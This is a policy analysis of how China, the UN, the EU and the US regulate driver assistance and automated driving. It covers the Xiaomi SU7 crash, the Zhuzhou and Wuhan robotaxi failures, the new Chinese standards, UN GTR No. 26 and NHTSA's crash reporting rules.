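Three failures in China drew wide attention between March 2025 and March 2026: a fatal crash in a car with Level 2 driver assistance, a robotaxi that ran over two pedestrians, and a robotaxi fleet that stopped in the middle of Wuhan's roads. Each time, the authorities or the company imposed restrictions within weeks. Permanent rules took longer, and officials had started work on most of them before the failures.

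### The Xiaomi crash of March 2025

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province, and caught fire. The three university students in it died. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, which controls speed, changes lanes and handles slip roads. This is a Level 2 function, so the driver was still responsible for driving.

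KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* describes the logs that Xiaomi released. The car was travelling at 116 km/h when it warned of an obstacle, and the driver took over within about a second. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. Fortune (2025) reports that the system had issued alerts earlier in the journey because the driver apparently wasn't holding the steering wheel.

Xiaomi's timeline put the collision two to four seconds after the warning. At 116 km/h, a car travels 64 metres in two seconds. It needs about 74 metres to stop under hard braking (7 m/s²), plus 32 metres for each second the driver takes to react. An alert driver might just have stopped in time with four seconds' warning, but two seconds would have been too short even if the driver had braked instantly.

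After the fatal SU7 crash, Xiaomi gave its driving and system data to the police (Caixin Global, 2025), and Tongling set up a special investigation team (Shen, *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three; company discloses details*). The families had questions about the battery and the car's emergency design (Huang, 2025, *Families Demand Answers After Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash*). No official account of the cause appears to be public, so most of what outsiders know about the last seconds before the crash comes from Xiaomi.

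### The measures of April 2025

On 16 April 2025, 18 days after the crash, MIIT called in nearly 60 representatives of carmakers. It told them to test driver assistance thoroughly, state its limits clearly, and stop exaggerating in their advertising. Reuters, which had seen a transcript, reported that companies could no longer advertise "smart driving" or "autonomous driving". They also needed approval to use software updates to test unfinished functions on customers' cars. Sidley later summarised the measures as banning certain operations, including unregulated public testing.

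Both restrictions address the problem of drivers not watching the road. Drivers are more likely to look away if they have bought a feature called "autonomous driving", and they have more reason to keep watching if their car is running a trial version.

Instructions given at a meeting have little legal force, but every carmaker there needed MIIT's approval for its next model and so had good reason to comply.

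In February 2025, a month before the crash, MIIT and SAMR issued a notice on approval, recalls and software updates. MIIT presented the meeting as a way to carry out that notice, so the crash probably explains the timing and the blunt wording better than it explains the policy.

### The mandatory standard for Level 2

GB 47955-2026 goes further by setting binding technical requirements for driver assistance. SAMR and the Standardization Administration approved it on 27 June 2026 (China Electronics News, 2026), and MIIT announced it on 2 July (Li, 2026, *National Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems Released*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers systems that keep a car in one lane, systems that also change lanes, and navigation-assisted systems like Xiaomi's, which more than 30 percent of new passenger cars had in 2026. It does not cover parking assistance.

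The drafters' explanatory note of September 2025 attributes a series of crashes to both inadequate systems and drivers who misused them. Misuse is hard to prevent because a driver who has watched a good Level 2 system steer perfectly for an hour struggles to keep paying attention.

The September 2025 draft of the standard tackled this in several ways, though its details may differ from the final text. A navigation-assisted system could not switch on until the driver had completed training and confirmed that they had read and understood the instructions. Above 10 km/h, it had to monitor both the driver's hands and the driver's eyes. If the driver ignored its warnings, the car had to stop by itself. The draft set these maximum times:

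| Stage | Hands off the wheel, eyes on the road | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First alert | 10 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Stronger alert | 10 seconds later | 3 seconds later |
| Warning to take control immediately | Not required | 5 seconds later |
| Car begins to stop itself | 10 seconds later | 10 seconds later |
| Total | 30 seconds | 23 seconds |

At 116 km/h, a car covers about 740 metres in 23 seconds. The alerts should get most drivers to look back at the road much sooner, but a driver could learn to glance up at each alert and then return to their phone. The April 2026 draft therefore required a lock-out, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released, Clarifying Driver Responsibility* (2026). The system had to stay off for a set time if the driver had looked away or let go of the wheel too often, or had forced the car to stop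 itself.

The draft also required tests of the system's ability. In one track test, the car had to detect roadworks and avoid hitting anything there. Most track tests took place at the highest speed the driver could set, so a company that let drivers set 120 km/h had to pass those tests at 120 km/h. Testers also had to drive for 72 hours on each type of road where the system worked.

The roadworks test matters most for a crash like the one at Tongling. The driver there responded to the obstacle warning almost immediately, so stricter alerts would have helped only if they had made the driver look up earlier.

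### The robotaxi in Zhuzhou

On 6 December 2025, a robotaxi run by the bike-sharing company Hello hit two pedestrians at or near a crossing in Zhuzhou, Hunan province. One of them was under the car until police and passers-by lifted it, Zhou and Lin reported in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*. Both pedestrians went into intensive care.

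Hello had entered the robotaxi business only that June and planned to have as many as 50,000 vehicles by 2027. The Wire China reported that its trial in Zhuzhou was just weeks old, that the cause of the incident was still unclear, and that cleaning had left the road wet. The authorities suspended the local service, which had not resumed when the AI Incident Database recorded the case. Police collected evidence from the company and commissioned technical tests of the vehicle.

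This crash put two people in hospital, and Caixin Global (2025) reported fears of a regulatory backlash across the industry, but no national restriction is known to have followed. An event less than four months later did lead to national restrictions, although police said nobody was injured.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stalled in the middle of roads in Wuhan, including major ring roads. Chinese media reported that more than 100 cars were affected, according to *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Star. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the news site ifeng, estimated 80 to 100 and reported several rear-end collisions.

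Some passengers got help much faster than others. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) quotes one who pressed the emergency button, reached customer service within seconds and got out. ifeng reported that another said the system hung up each time he pressed the button, and that he had to call more than 20 times before anyone answered. The commentary describes a passenger who spent nearly two hours on an elevated road before traffic police rescued them.

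The police initially blamed a system fault. According to the commentary, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal risk maneuver. If that is right, each car may have behaved as its designers intended, and the mistake was designing the cars to stop in their lane when they lost the connection. Neither Baidu nor the authorities have confirmed this explanation.

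Apollo Go suspended its whole Wuhan service the next day. On 2 April, the city's transport bureau said it would publish the findings of its investigation. CGTN (2026) reported that MIIT, the MPS and the Ministry of Transport held a meeting on 14 April and told local authorities across the country to inspect their own trials, strengthen supervision and improve their emergency response.

Regulators also stopped issuing new Level 4 permits nationwide, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources. This prevented companies from adding robotaxis to their fleets, starting new tests or expanding to new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*), and the ministries did not comment. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports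 that permits were available again by late July.

The freeze applied to Baidu's competitors too, although Pony AI and WeRide said their existing services were running normally. It makes sense to pause expansion while checking whether other fleets have the same weakness. But no agency is known to have published the order, its reasons or the conditions for lifting it, so a company could hardly challenge the order or know how to meet those conditions.

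In early August, Apollo Go returned to three districts of Wuhan, away from the busiest central roads. Users in one district completed trips, while some in another waited a long time without getting a car. By early September, Baidu still had not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed, and there was no sign of the findings the city had promised. Other robotaxi companies may depend on cloud services in the same way, and they would benefit from knowing what failed.

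### The inspection campaign of 2026

On 27 August 2026, MIIT, the MPS, SAMR and the Ministry of Ecology and Environment launched a one-year campaign on the quality of road vehicles. It is an enforcement campaign and covers much more than automation. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* lists the items that concern automated driving and driver assistance. Besides the retention of logs, inspectors will check whether:

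- companies have tested these functions adequately
- they have considered foreseeable misuse and extreme conditions
- their advertising matches what the cars can do
- cars and cloud platforms have adequate data security, cybersecurity and AI safety protections.

Advertising and testing were also the main subjects of the April 2025 meeting, so MIIT evidently thought companies needed to be told again. The item on cloud platforms would cover a weakness like the one suspected in Wuhan, although the agencies have not linked the campaign to any particular failure.

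The testing organisations will also face scrutiny. In early August, MIIT said it would urge them to act as "gatekeepers" for product safety and would work with other departments to punish those with problems, according to Zhitongcaijing (2026). This matters for GB 44721-2026 too, because third parties will carry out its confirmation tests. The threat of punishment gives laboratories a reason to be strict even if they depend on carmakers for their income.

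The campaign runs until about August 2027, so it will overlap with the first months of both mandatory standards.

### Who has to pay?

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on disputes involving AI. It guides judges in applying existing law, and courts can use it now. Article 11 covers crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. Compensation still depends on the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law, and victims can claim against the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash.

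The opinion also covers crashes in which both a driver using assistance was at fault and the car was defective. Suppose a driver is looking at his phone when a Level 2 system steers into a barrier that it should have detected. Neither the driver nor the manufacturer can escape a claim simply by blaming the other. If the seller described the car as self-driving, the buyer may have a separate remedy for the misleading description.

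The opinion also lets courts demand true and complete crash data from manufacturers, sellers and operators. If the families in the Xiaomi case had sued without courts having this power, they would have had to rely largely on what the company chose to release.

The draft Road Traffic Safety Law separately addresses who answers to the police for a traffic violation. Under Article 97, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible if the ADS was driving. According to the unofficial *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, the company could avoid responsibility only by proving that the ADS had nothing to do with the violation. Putting the burden of proof on the company is sensible because it has the design documents and most of the data. If the ADS is off or the car has only driver assistance, the ordinary rules for drivers would apply.

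Local rules, such as Jiaxing's, generally hold the vehicle's owner or user responsible instead. Under Shenzhen's 2022 law, if an automated vehicle is at fault in a crash, its driver pays compensation. If the vehicle is fully driverless, its owner or manager pays. Whoever pays can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if the vehicle was defective.

This approach worked fairly well for trials, where the owner was often the company developing the system. It makes much less sense when a teacher buys a Level 3 car. She can't inspect or repair its software, so fining her for its mistakes wouldn't prevent the next one.

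Fines alone would not put much pressure on a carmaker. Under the current law, a driver pays at most 200 yuan for an ordinary traffic violation. Article 101 of the draft law provides a stronger power. A joint risk assessment could lead to a system being suspended or banned, or to a recall. The company might also have to repair or replace cars, take them back or pay compensation. A suspension would deal with all cars that have the same faulty software at once. The draft law is not yet in force, and its effect would depend on how readily the authorities used this power against large domestic companies.

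### Did the crashes cause the new rules?

China has tightened its rules after visible failures, but the failures played different parts:

| Change | Preceding event | Earlier work | Likely effect of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT's instructions, April 2025 | Xiaomi crash | Notice of February 2025 | Quicker and stricter enforcement |
| Level 2 standard, GB 47955-2026 | Xiaomi crash | Drafting since January 2024 | Perhaps faster drafting |
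| Door-handle standard | Xiaomi crash | None known | Prompted the drafting |
| Self-inspections and permit freeze, April 2026 | Wuhan stoppage | None known | Caused them |
| Level 3 and 4 standard, GB 44721-2026 | Zhuzhou crash and Wuhan stoppage | In MIIT's work plan for 2025 | Perhaps changed some details |

Drafting of the Level 2 standard began before the fatal Xiaomi SU7 crash, although the OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025), an AI-generated summary, says the crash led regulators to finalise stricter rules. The drafters had already held nine meetings, the last about two weeks before the crash. In November 2024 they had discussed how quickly a car should warn a driver whose hands or eyes are off the task. *Research on Management System of L2 Partial Automation Regulations* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had also called for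 stronger supervision of Level 2 because China had no binding rules for it.

The crash may still have sped up the work. About three weeks after it, company representatives met in Tianjin for nine days and wrote the first complete draft. But they already had version 0.8 from the March meeting, so a long writing session may have been the next step anyway. The roadworks test looks like a response to Tongling, though the drafters say only that their scenarios came from UN rules, existing Chinese standards and typical crashes. Later, 64 organisations sent in 1,764 comments. Xiaomi was among the companies that helped draft the standard.

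The evidence that a crash led to new rules is better for door handles. Regulators began drafting requirements for them after the March crash, according to Bloomberg's *Xiaomi Driver Death Fuels China Push For New EV Door Design* (2025). In October 2025, bystanders could not open the doors of another burning SU7, and its driver died. The resulting mandatory standard, which requires a mechanical way to open the doors, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

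The Wuhan stoppage could not have prompted GB 44721-2026, because MIIT had already published a full draft in February. But the June draft required a Level 4 system to respond reasonably by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, which the cars in Wuhan seem to have done badly. The February draft had already limited the role of remote assistance, so the stoppage at most made an existing requirement stricter.

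Cities and ministries can impose restrictions within weeks of a failure because they already have the power to stop issuing permits. A technical standard takes years to write, so one can follow a crash quickly only if experts have already done most of the drafting. For frontier AI, this suggests that the response to a serious failure would depend on which permits and draft standards already existed, as well as on how alarmed officials were.

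These well-known cases probably make crashes seem more influential than they are, because crashes that led to no response attract less attention. The Zhuzhou crash is a partial counterexample, and there may be others that the public never heard about. Regulators have also acted without any physical harm. They froze robotaxi approvals for several months from late 2024 to calm the public, after people in Wuhan protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work.

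## How do the UN and EU rules compare?

China drafted GB 44721-2026 while helping to negotiate UN rules on the same subject, and the two sets of rules place similar requirements on manufacturers. Governments approved the UN rules in Geneva in June 2026, about five weeks before China issued its standard. However, neither of the two UN texts directly binds Chinese carmakers, and a car that passes China's inspections still needs separate approval before it can be sold in Europe.

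### The UN vehicle forum and its two treaties

At the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, government representatives from several dozen countries agree on technical rules for vehicles. The forum belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but China, Japan and the United States also take part. A working party on automated and connected vehicles, set up in 2018, prepares the rules on ADS.

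The forum administers two treaties. Under the 1958 Agreement, countries adopt UN Regulations and recognise each other's approvals. For example, if the Dutch authority approves a car's brakes under a UN Regulation that Japan also applies, Japan has to accept that approval. The manufacturer avoids a second round of tests, but Japan has to trust the Dutch inspectors.

The 1998 Agreement produces Global Technical Regulations (GTRs) and has no mutual recognition. A GTR is a common text that each member considers for its own law, so it also suits countries that do not approve vehicles before sale. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each member should then begin its national process for adopting all or part of the GTR. If it concludes that it cannot, it notifies the forum in writing and gives the reason. Members may also set stricter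 rules of their own.

The EU belongs to both treaties, as a Council decision on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, confirms. China and the United States belong only to the 1998 Agreement. The voting rules, which the Council of the European Union sets out, differ as well:

| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Members | EU, but not China or the United States | EU, China and the United States |
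| Vote needed | Qualified majority of members present and voting | Unanimity of members present and voting |
| Effect | Members that apply a regulation accept each other's approvals | Members consider the text for their own law |
| ADS rules | UN Regulation No. 185 | GTR No. 26 |
| Status in early December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established 24 June 2026; no direct effect on manufacturers |

### GTR No. 26 and Regulation No. 185

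Twelve members, including China, the EU, Russia and the United States, voted for GTR No. 26, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, which did not block it.

Regulation No. 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the members of the 1958 Agreement object. They have six months to do so under a treaty notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. Any member can still opt out of applying the regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier date, reporting in June that the new rules would enter into force in roughly a month.

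The drafters wanted the same technical requirements under both treaties. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one late change to the GTR replaced a reference to the "approval authority" with the word "assessment", presumably because some members of the 1998 Agreement have no such authority.

The UN and EU rules both require a safety management system, a safety case, an on-board data recorder, and testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads. Manufacturers must also document each simulation tool's scope and limits.

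The requirements for driving itself are very general. Under one clause in the draft GTR, the ADS's driving "shall not cause a collision". If an automated car stops at a red light and a van runs into the back of it, the ADS has not caused the collision. But if the car brakes hard for a plastic bag and the van runs into it, whether the ADS caused the collision is less clear. Sidley found no numerical performance requirements in the draft that would settle such a case.

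The UN benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", is similarly open to interpretation. A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers decide how to apply it, without favoring any one method, as long as they explain the method they use. Two companies could therefore assume different reaction times for this driver.

The texts also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use. If a company's robotaxis kept stopping abruptly for steam rising from manholes, the draft GTR would require the company to have a process for noticing the pattern, investigating it, reporting safety-relevant events to the authorities and revising its list of hazards. The evidence supporting the approval would then grow as the vehicles are used.

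Two older UN Regulations cover lower levels of automation. No. 157 governs Level 3 lane-keeping systems. No. 171 governs Level 2 driver assistance and has been in force since 22 September 2024, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). In June 2026 the forum also amended about 90 other regulations so they would work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals.

### Does China's standard cover the UN requirements?

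The industry ministry, MIIT, says that GB 44721-2026 fully covers the core technical requirements of GTR No. 26 and adds to them. The two compare as follows:

| Subject | GTR No. 26 | GB 44721-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management | Covers the whole life of the ADS, with independent internal and external audits | Covers design, production and use after sale; inspectors examine it |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that no unreasonable risk remains | Same structure; inspectors check that it is complete and robust |
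| Testing | Simulation, track and road tests; authorities may demand more | Same three methods, plus third-party tests with uniform scenarios |
| Monitoring in use | Manufacturers monitor, investigate and report safety-relevant events | Manufacturers manage safety after sale; MIIT is still preparing supporting rules on incidents |
| User information | Safe interaction between user and ADS, with immediate feedback on activation | User training, and disclosure of the system's limits through several channels |
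| Levels 3 and 4 | General requirements for ADS | Additional, separate requirements for each level |

Outside readings broadly support MIIT, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. SESEC, which represents European standards bodies in China, describes the final standard as aligned with the GTR and more detailed, but cites MIIT's own announcement as its source. Sidley examined the February draft itself and found that it relied heavily on the UN text "in certain aspects", a more modest claim about an earlier version. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's delegate told the working party in January that the national rule was based on the draft GTR, with more detailed provisions.

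MIIT's claim is convincing for safety management, the safety case and testing, where the two texts have the same structure. It is least certain for monitoring in use. SESEC reports that MIIT is still developing supporting rules on data logging and incident management, and the planned standard on reporting safety events to a national platform is unlikely to be finished before 2028. China may end up with everything the GTR requires, but spread over several instruments that take effect at different times. The claim also covers only the requirements that MIIT considers "core".

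China's additions are clearest in the rules on stopping. The final Chinese standard settles some points that the drafts had left open, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a UN document on the standard. A Level 3 car may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe to reach. Afterwards, the ADS cannot be switched back on until the vehicle has been restarted. A Level 4 vehicle that cannot reach a safe area may stop at the roadside or in its own lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

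According to the same summary, all vehicle types must comply by 1 July 2028, a month earlier than in the June draft.

Some of China's additions go beyond GTR No. 26 but not beyond UN rules as a whole, because the drafters also borrowed from Regulation No. 157. They extended both the general text of GTR No. 26 and the more specific text of Regulation No. 157.

The rules on user information are a more distinctive addition. According to SESEC, manufacturers must explain the system's limits in several places, including the owner's manual, dashboards and websites. This makes sense because carmakers in China have exaggerated what their systems can do.

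China's uniform test scenarios make it easier for MIIT to compare results than if each manufacturer designed its own tests, because every company's car has to deal with, for example, the same electric bicycle at the same junction. But a European carmaker that has already tested its system for the UN rules will have to test it again for China. In *China Unveils Mandatory ADS Safety Standards, Aligning with UN Global Tech Regulation* (2026), SESEC expects alignment with the UN to simplify basic compliance for European companies, but expects China's local requirements and tight timetable to raise their costs.

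The stricter requirements may also favour cars with several kinds of sensor over those with cameras alone. In *China's Mandatory L3/L4 Standard for Autonomous Driving*, which summarises a report sold by the consultancy Counterpoint, Li (2026) attributes this advantage to the rules on fault tolerance and detection range. The standard does not require lidar, but its performance requirements could have a similar effect if cameras struggle to meet them.

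### Approval in the European Union

The EU had rules for driverless vehicles four years before the UN did. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how authorities approve the ADS of "fully automated" vehicles, which need no driver to take over. In the EU, Level 3 cars come under UN Regulation No. 157 instead, while China covers both types of vehicle in one standard.

The regulation allows three uses:

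- carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, as a robotaxi does
- driving a predefined route between fixed points, such as two freight depots
- automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself after the driver gets out.

The manufacturer must have a safety management system, document why the ADS is free of unreasonable risk, and report data from vehicles in use. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. On its own, this definition would set a lower bar than China's benchmark of a competent and attentive driver, who is safer than average.

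The EU also strictly limits what remote operators may do. They may confirm a manoeuvre that the ADS proposes while the vehicle is stationary, but they may not drive. After a minimal risk manoeuvre, the operator can ask the ADS to move the vehicle to a better place at up to 6 km/h. At that speed, clearing 100 metres of tunnel takes a minute, which is much better than waiting for a recovery lorry. This option would not help a car that had lost its connection, as the robotaxis in Wuhan reportedly had.

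The main constraint has been the EU's small-series limit, under which owners can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year across the Union. At that rate, the 50,000 robotaxis that the Chinese company Hello planned to have by 2027 would take more than 33 years to register if they were all of one type. The Commission had intended to adopt rules for unlimited production by July 2024.

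In March 2026 the European Commission lifted the limit for valet parking only. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March, caps the speed of these systems at 30 km/h and requires them to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in front of the car, including those that suddenly cross its path. Such an absolute rule is realistic only at very low speeds. Assuming a half-second delay before braking at 6 m/s², a car moving at 10 km/h can stop in about 2 metres, while a robotaxi at 50 km/h needs 23 metres.

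In the parking tests, testers place an object in locations such as behind a curve, on a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The object represents the smallest road user that the system can detect. The manufacturer specifies that size, but the approval authority sets the criteria for passing. China's ADS standard excludes automated parking, but MIIT has drafted a separate mandatory standard for it, which is open for comment until 19 December 2026.

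Even with EU approval, a robotaxi company may need permission from each member state where it wants to operate, because member states still regulate traffic and local transport services. China's pilot has similar local limits, but the draft Road Traffic Safety Law would lift them for approved vehicles, which would make China more open than the EU in this respect.

### China's part in the drafting

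China, Canada, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States co-chaired the group that drafted the UN texts. The group held 11 hybrid and 24 online meetings in the two years before the vote. China has also been a vice-chair of the parent working party, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026).

*Automated driving global code greenlit* (Ma, 2026) reports that MIIT organised Chinese institutes and companies to submit dozens of technical proposals and share data from tracks, public roads and trials with connected infrastructure. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) credits China with "leading the drafting of the regulation's core contents". People's Daily Online's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) quotes a senior UN official who called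 China's role "significant and constructive", though he was speaking to China's state news agency. The UN's records show that China was one of six joint leaders, but not that it contributed more than the other five.

China also took in ideas from abroad. The EU's 2022 regulation already required a safety management system, documented safety arguments, scenario-based tests and reports from vehicles in use. China did not introduce similar duties for companies until its mandatory standard, which MIIT wrote during the UN negotiations. China probably learned at least as much from the talks as it contributed, which helps explain how it could write a detailed standard with so few results from its own national pilot.

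*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that in November 2026 China joined Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in asking the forum to authorise a second phase of the work. The proposal requests permission to draft, so it does not itself change GTR No. 26 or Regulation No. 185, but it foresees at least two rounds of amendments to them. Intermediate drafts would be due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

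The drafters still have much to do. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for a meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026 includes end-to-end systems, in which a neural network handles the whole process from sensor data to driving. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that an earlier list of open issues included software updates and a review of the mutual recognition provisions. A representative of Sentient Futures has proposed counting animals as road users. The draft already dealt with animals' behaviour on the road, and some experts wondered whether the change would require an ADS to respond to insects.

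*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules the start of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as proof that the technology is safe.

### Why did rivals cooperate?

American and Chinese officials jointly led the drafting of these rules, although Sidley notes that the American transport department describes its recent work on automated vehicles as part of "a race with China to out-innovate".

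One reason is that they face the same technical problem. Neither mileage nor a fixed list of tests is enough to prove that an ADS is safe, so a safety case, an inspection of the company and monitoring after sale are sensible in any country.

Exporters also gain from common rules. Manufacturers feared that other countries would block vehicles they had developed for one market, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. Common rules matter to China, which exported 6.343 million vehicles in the first 11 months of 2025, 18.7 percent more than a year earlier, according to industry association figures in *Global Autonomous Driving Policies & Regulations and Automotive Market Access Research Report*. Although China is not a party to the 1958 Agreement, a Chinese carmaker can apply to a European authority for approval under Regulation No. 185 once the regulation is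 in force. Other parties that apply the regulation would then have to recognise the approval.

Exports alone do not explain China's domestic rules. If they were the only aim, China could have copied the GTR unchanged and spared its carmakers the extra work. The requirement to pull over instead of stopping in the lane applies to every company selling in China, most of which are Chinese, and its obvious purpose is safety. The motive for the local test scenarios is harder to judge. Chinese roads do have unusual hazards, but the scenarios also favor domestic companies, which already train their systems on those roads.

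Cooperation also required little of governments. None had to accept foreign approvals or give up control of its own market, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the GTR into its law. Under the 1998 Agreement, a single vote against the GTR would have blocked it, which probably helps explain why it has so few numerical limits that a government might reject. The vote therefore shows that China and its rivals agree on how a company should argue that its system is safe, but not on how safe it must be. An agreement on frontier AI could start with the same kind of procedural rules, but one that limited which models a country could build would require governments to give up much more than they did in Geneva.

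## How does the United States regulate automated vehicles?

The United States voted for the UN's global regulation on ADS, but it has no national standard for how well an ADS must drive. A company can usually sell a car with an ADS without asking the federal government first. Federal officials act mainly after something goes wrong, and each state decides whether driverless cars may use its roads.

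### Certification by the manufacturer

NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet these standards. If a car later fails a standard or has a dangerous defect, the manufacturer must recall it and fix it free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall, but manufacturers usually start one before NHTSA orders it.

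Federal law requires these standards to be objective. For example, one test in the brake standard requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. A clause like the UN's "shall not cause a collision" would be hard to turn into an objective standard.

NHTSA has written objective tests for narrower functions, such as automatic emergency braking. Its 2024 standard sets the speeds at which a car must avoid hitting a dummy pedestrian, by day and in the dark. But an ADS also has to merge, give way, and judge whether a child on the pavement is about to run into the road. Sidley notes that NHTSA has so far put much of its effort into adapting old standards to driverless vehicles.

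A robotaxi with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can meet every federal standard, although none of them covers the software that drives it. NHTSA can still act on that software under the rules on defects. It treats an automated driving system as "motor vehicle equipment", so it can investigate a dangerous one and force a recall even without a standard for how well the system must drive.

### Cars without a steering wheel

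Some standards assume a human driver, for instance by requiring a brake pedal. A company that wants to sell a car without one needs an exemption. NHTSA must find, among other things, that the exemption is in the public interest, and it can normally exempt at most 2,500 of a manufacturer's vehicles a year. Here the American system resembles type approval, because officials review the company's evidence before sale.

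Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). The exemption lasts two years.

Tesla deployed its Cybercab robotaxi in Austin, Texas, and by September the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) was investigating whether the car met the safety standards. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA quoted by Bode on the technology site Techdirt, thinks the investigation shows that the agency is "super frustrated with Tesla". Because US manufacturers certify their own cars, a company can put a car on the road first and argue about compliance later. In China, the police would not register a car without the industry ministry's approval, except for trials.

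### The rules NHTSA is writing

On 3 September 2026 the US Department of Transportation published a national strategy for automated vehicles, which builds on a framework that NHTSA announced in April 2025. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the strategy replaces the department's earlier policy statements and creates no binding duties. In it, the department promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", according to its *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

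NHTSA is working on several rules:

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Removing the brake-pedal requirement for driverless vehicles | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Lighting for automated vehicles, including cyan lights | Proposed on 23 October 2026 |
| Other standards that assume a driver, such as the one on gear selection | NHTSA has announced three rulemakings |
| Driving competence of an ADS | Early stage; NHTSA planned to request comments in October 2026 |
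| Crash reporting | Order in force; NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation |

Most of these proposals would remove obstacles or adapt equipment rules. Carter (2026), in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, suggests that the lighting proposal particularly suits Tesla.

The rule on driving competence would be the closest American equivalent to GB 44721-2026. NHTSA wants to identify "behavioral competencies" and write a test for each. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. He aims to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, about 18 months after China's standard takes effect.

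NHTSA also puts informal pressure on companies. In July 2026, Morrison told them to fix a "clear pattern" of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). This resembles the Chinese industry ministry's meeting with carmakers after the Xiaomi crash. Unlike the ministry, NHTSA cannot refuse to approve a company's next model. It would have to show that a car had a defect or broke a standard to force a change.

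City transport officials also want more attention to this problem. NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), which responds to NHTSA's request for input on its updated framework, focuses mainly on the needs of cities and first responders.

### Crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies if an ADS or a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a driver taking over at the last moment does not exempt the company from reporting.

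NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the deadlines:

- Within five days, companies must report a crash that kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For an ADS, they must also report a crash after which a vehicle needs towing.
- By the 15th of the following month, they must report other ADS crashes with property damage if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, if the automated vehicle hit something or if no other vehicle was involved.

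The 2025 amendment to NHTSA's crash-reporting order stopped requiring companies to report many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary robotaxi. NHTSA received fourteen comments on the order in spring 2026, most of which supported it but proposed changes. The agency left the order unchanged and declined to add near misses because reporting them would create extra work for companies.

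Under US rules, companies would have had to report a fatal crash like Xiaomi's within five days. They would also have had to report some of the rear-end collisions during the Wuhan stoppage, but not the robotaxis that blocked roads without a crash.

NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* provides data up to 15 May 2026 and explains their limits. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the description of what happened. These are among the most useful for working out why a car crashed.

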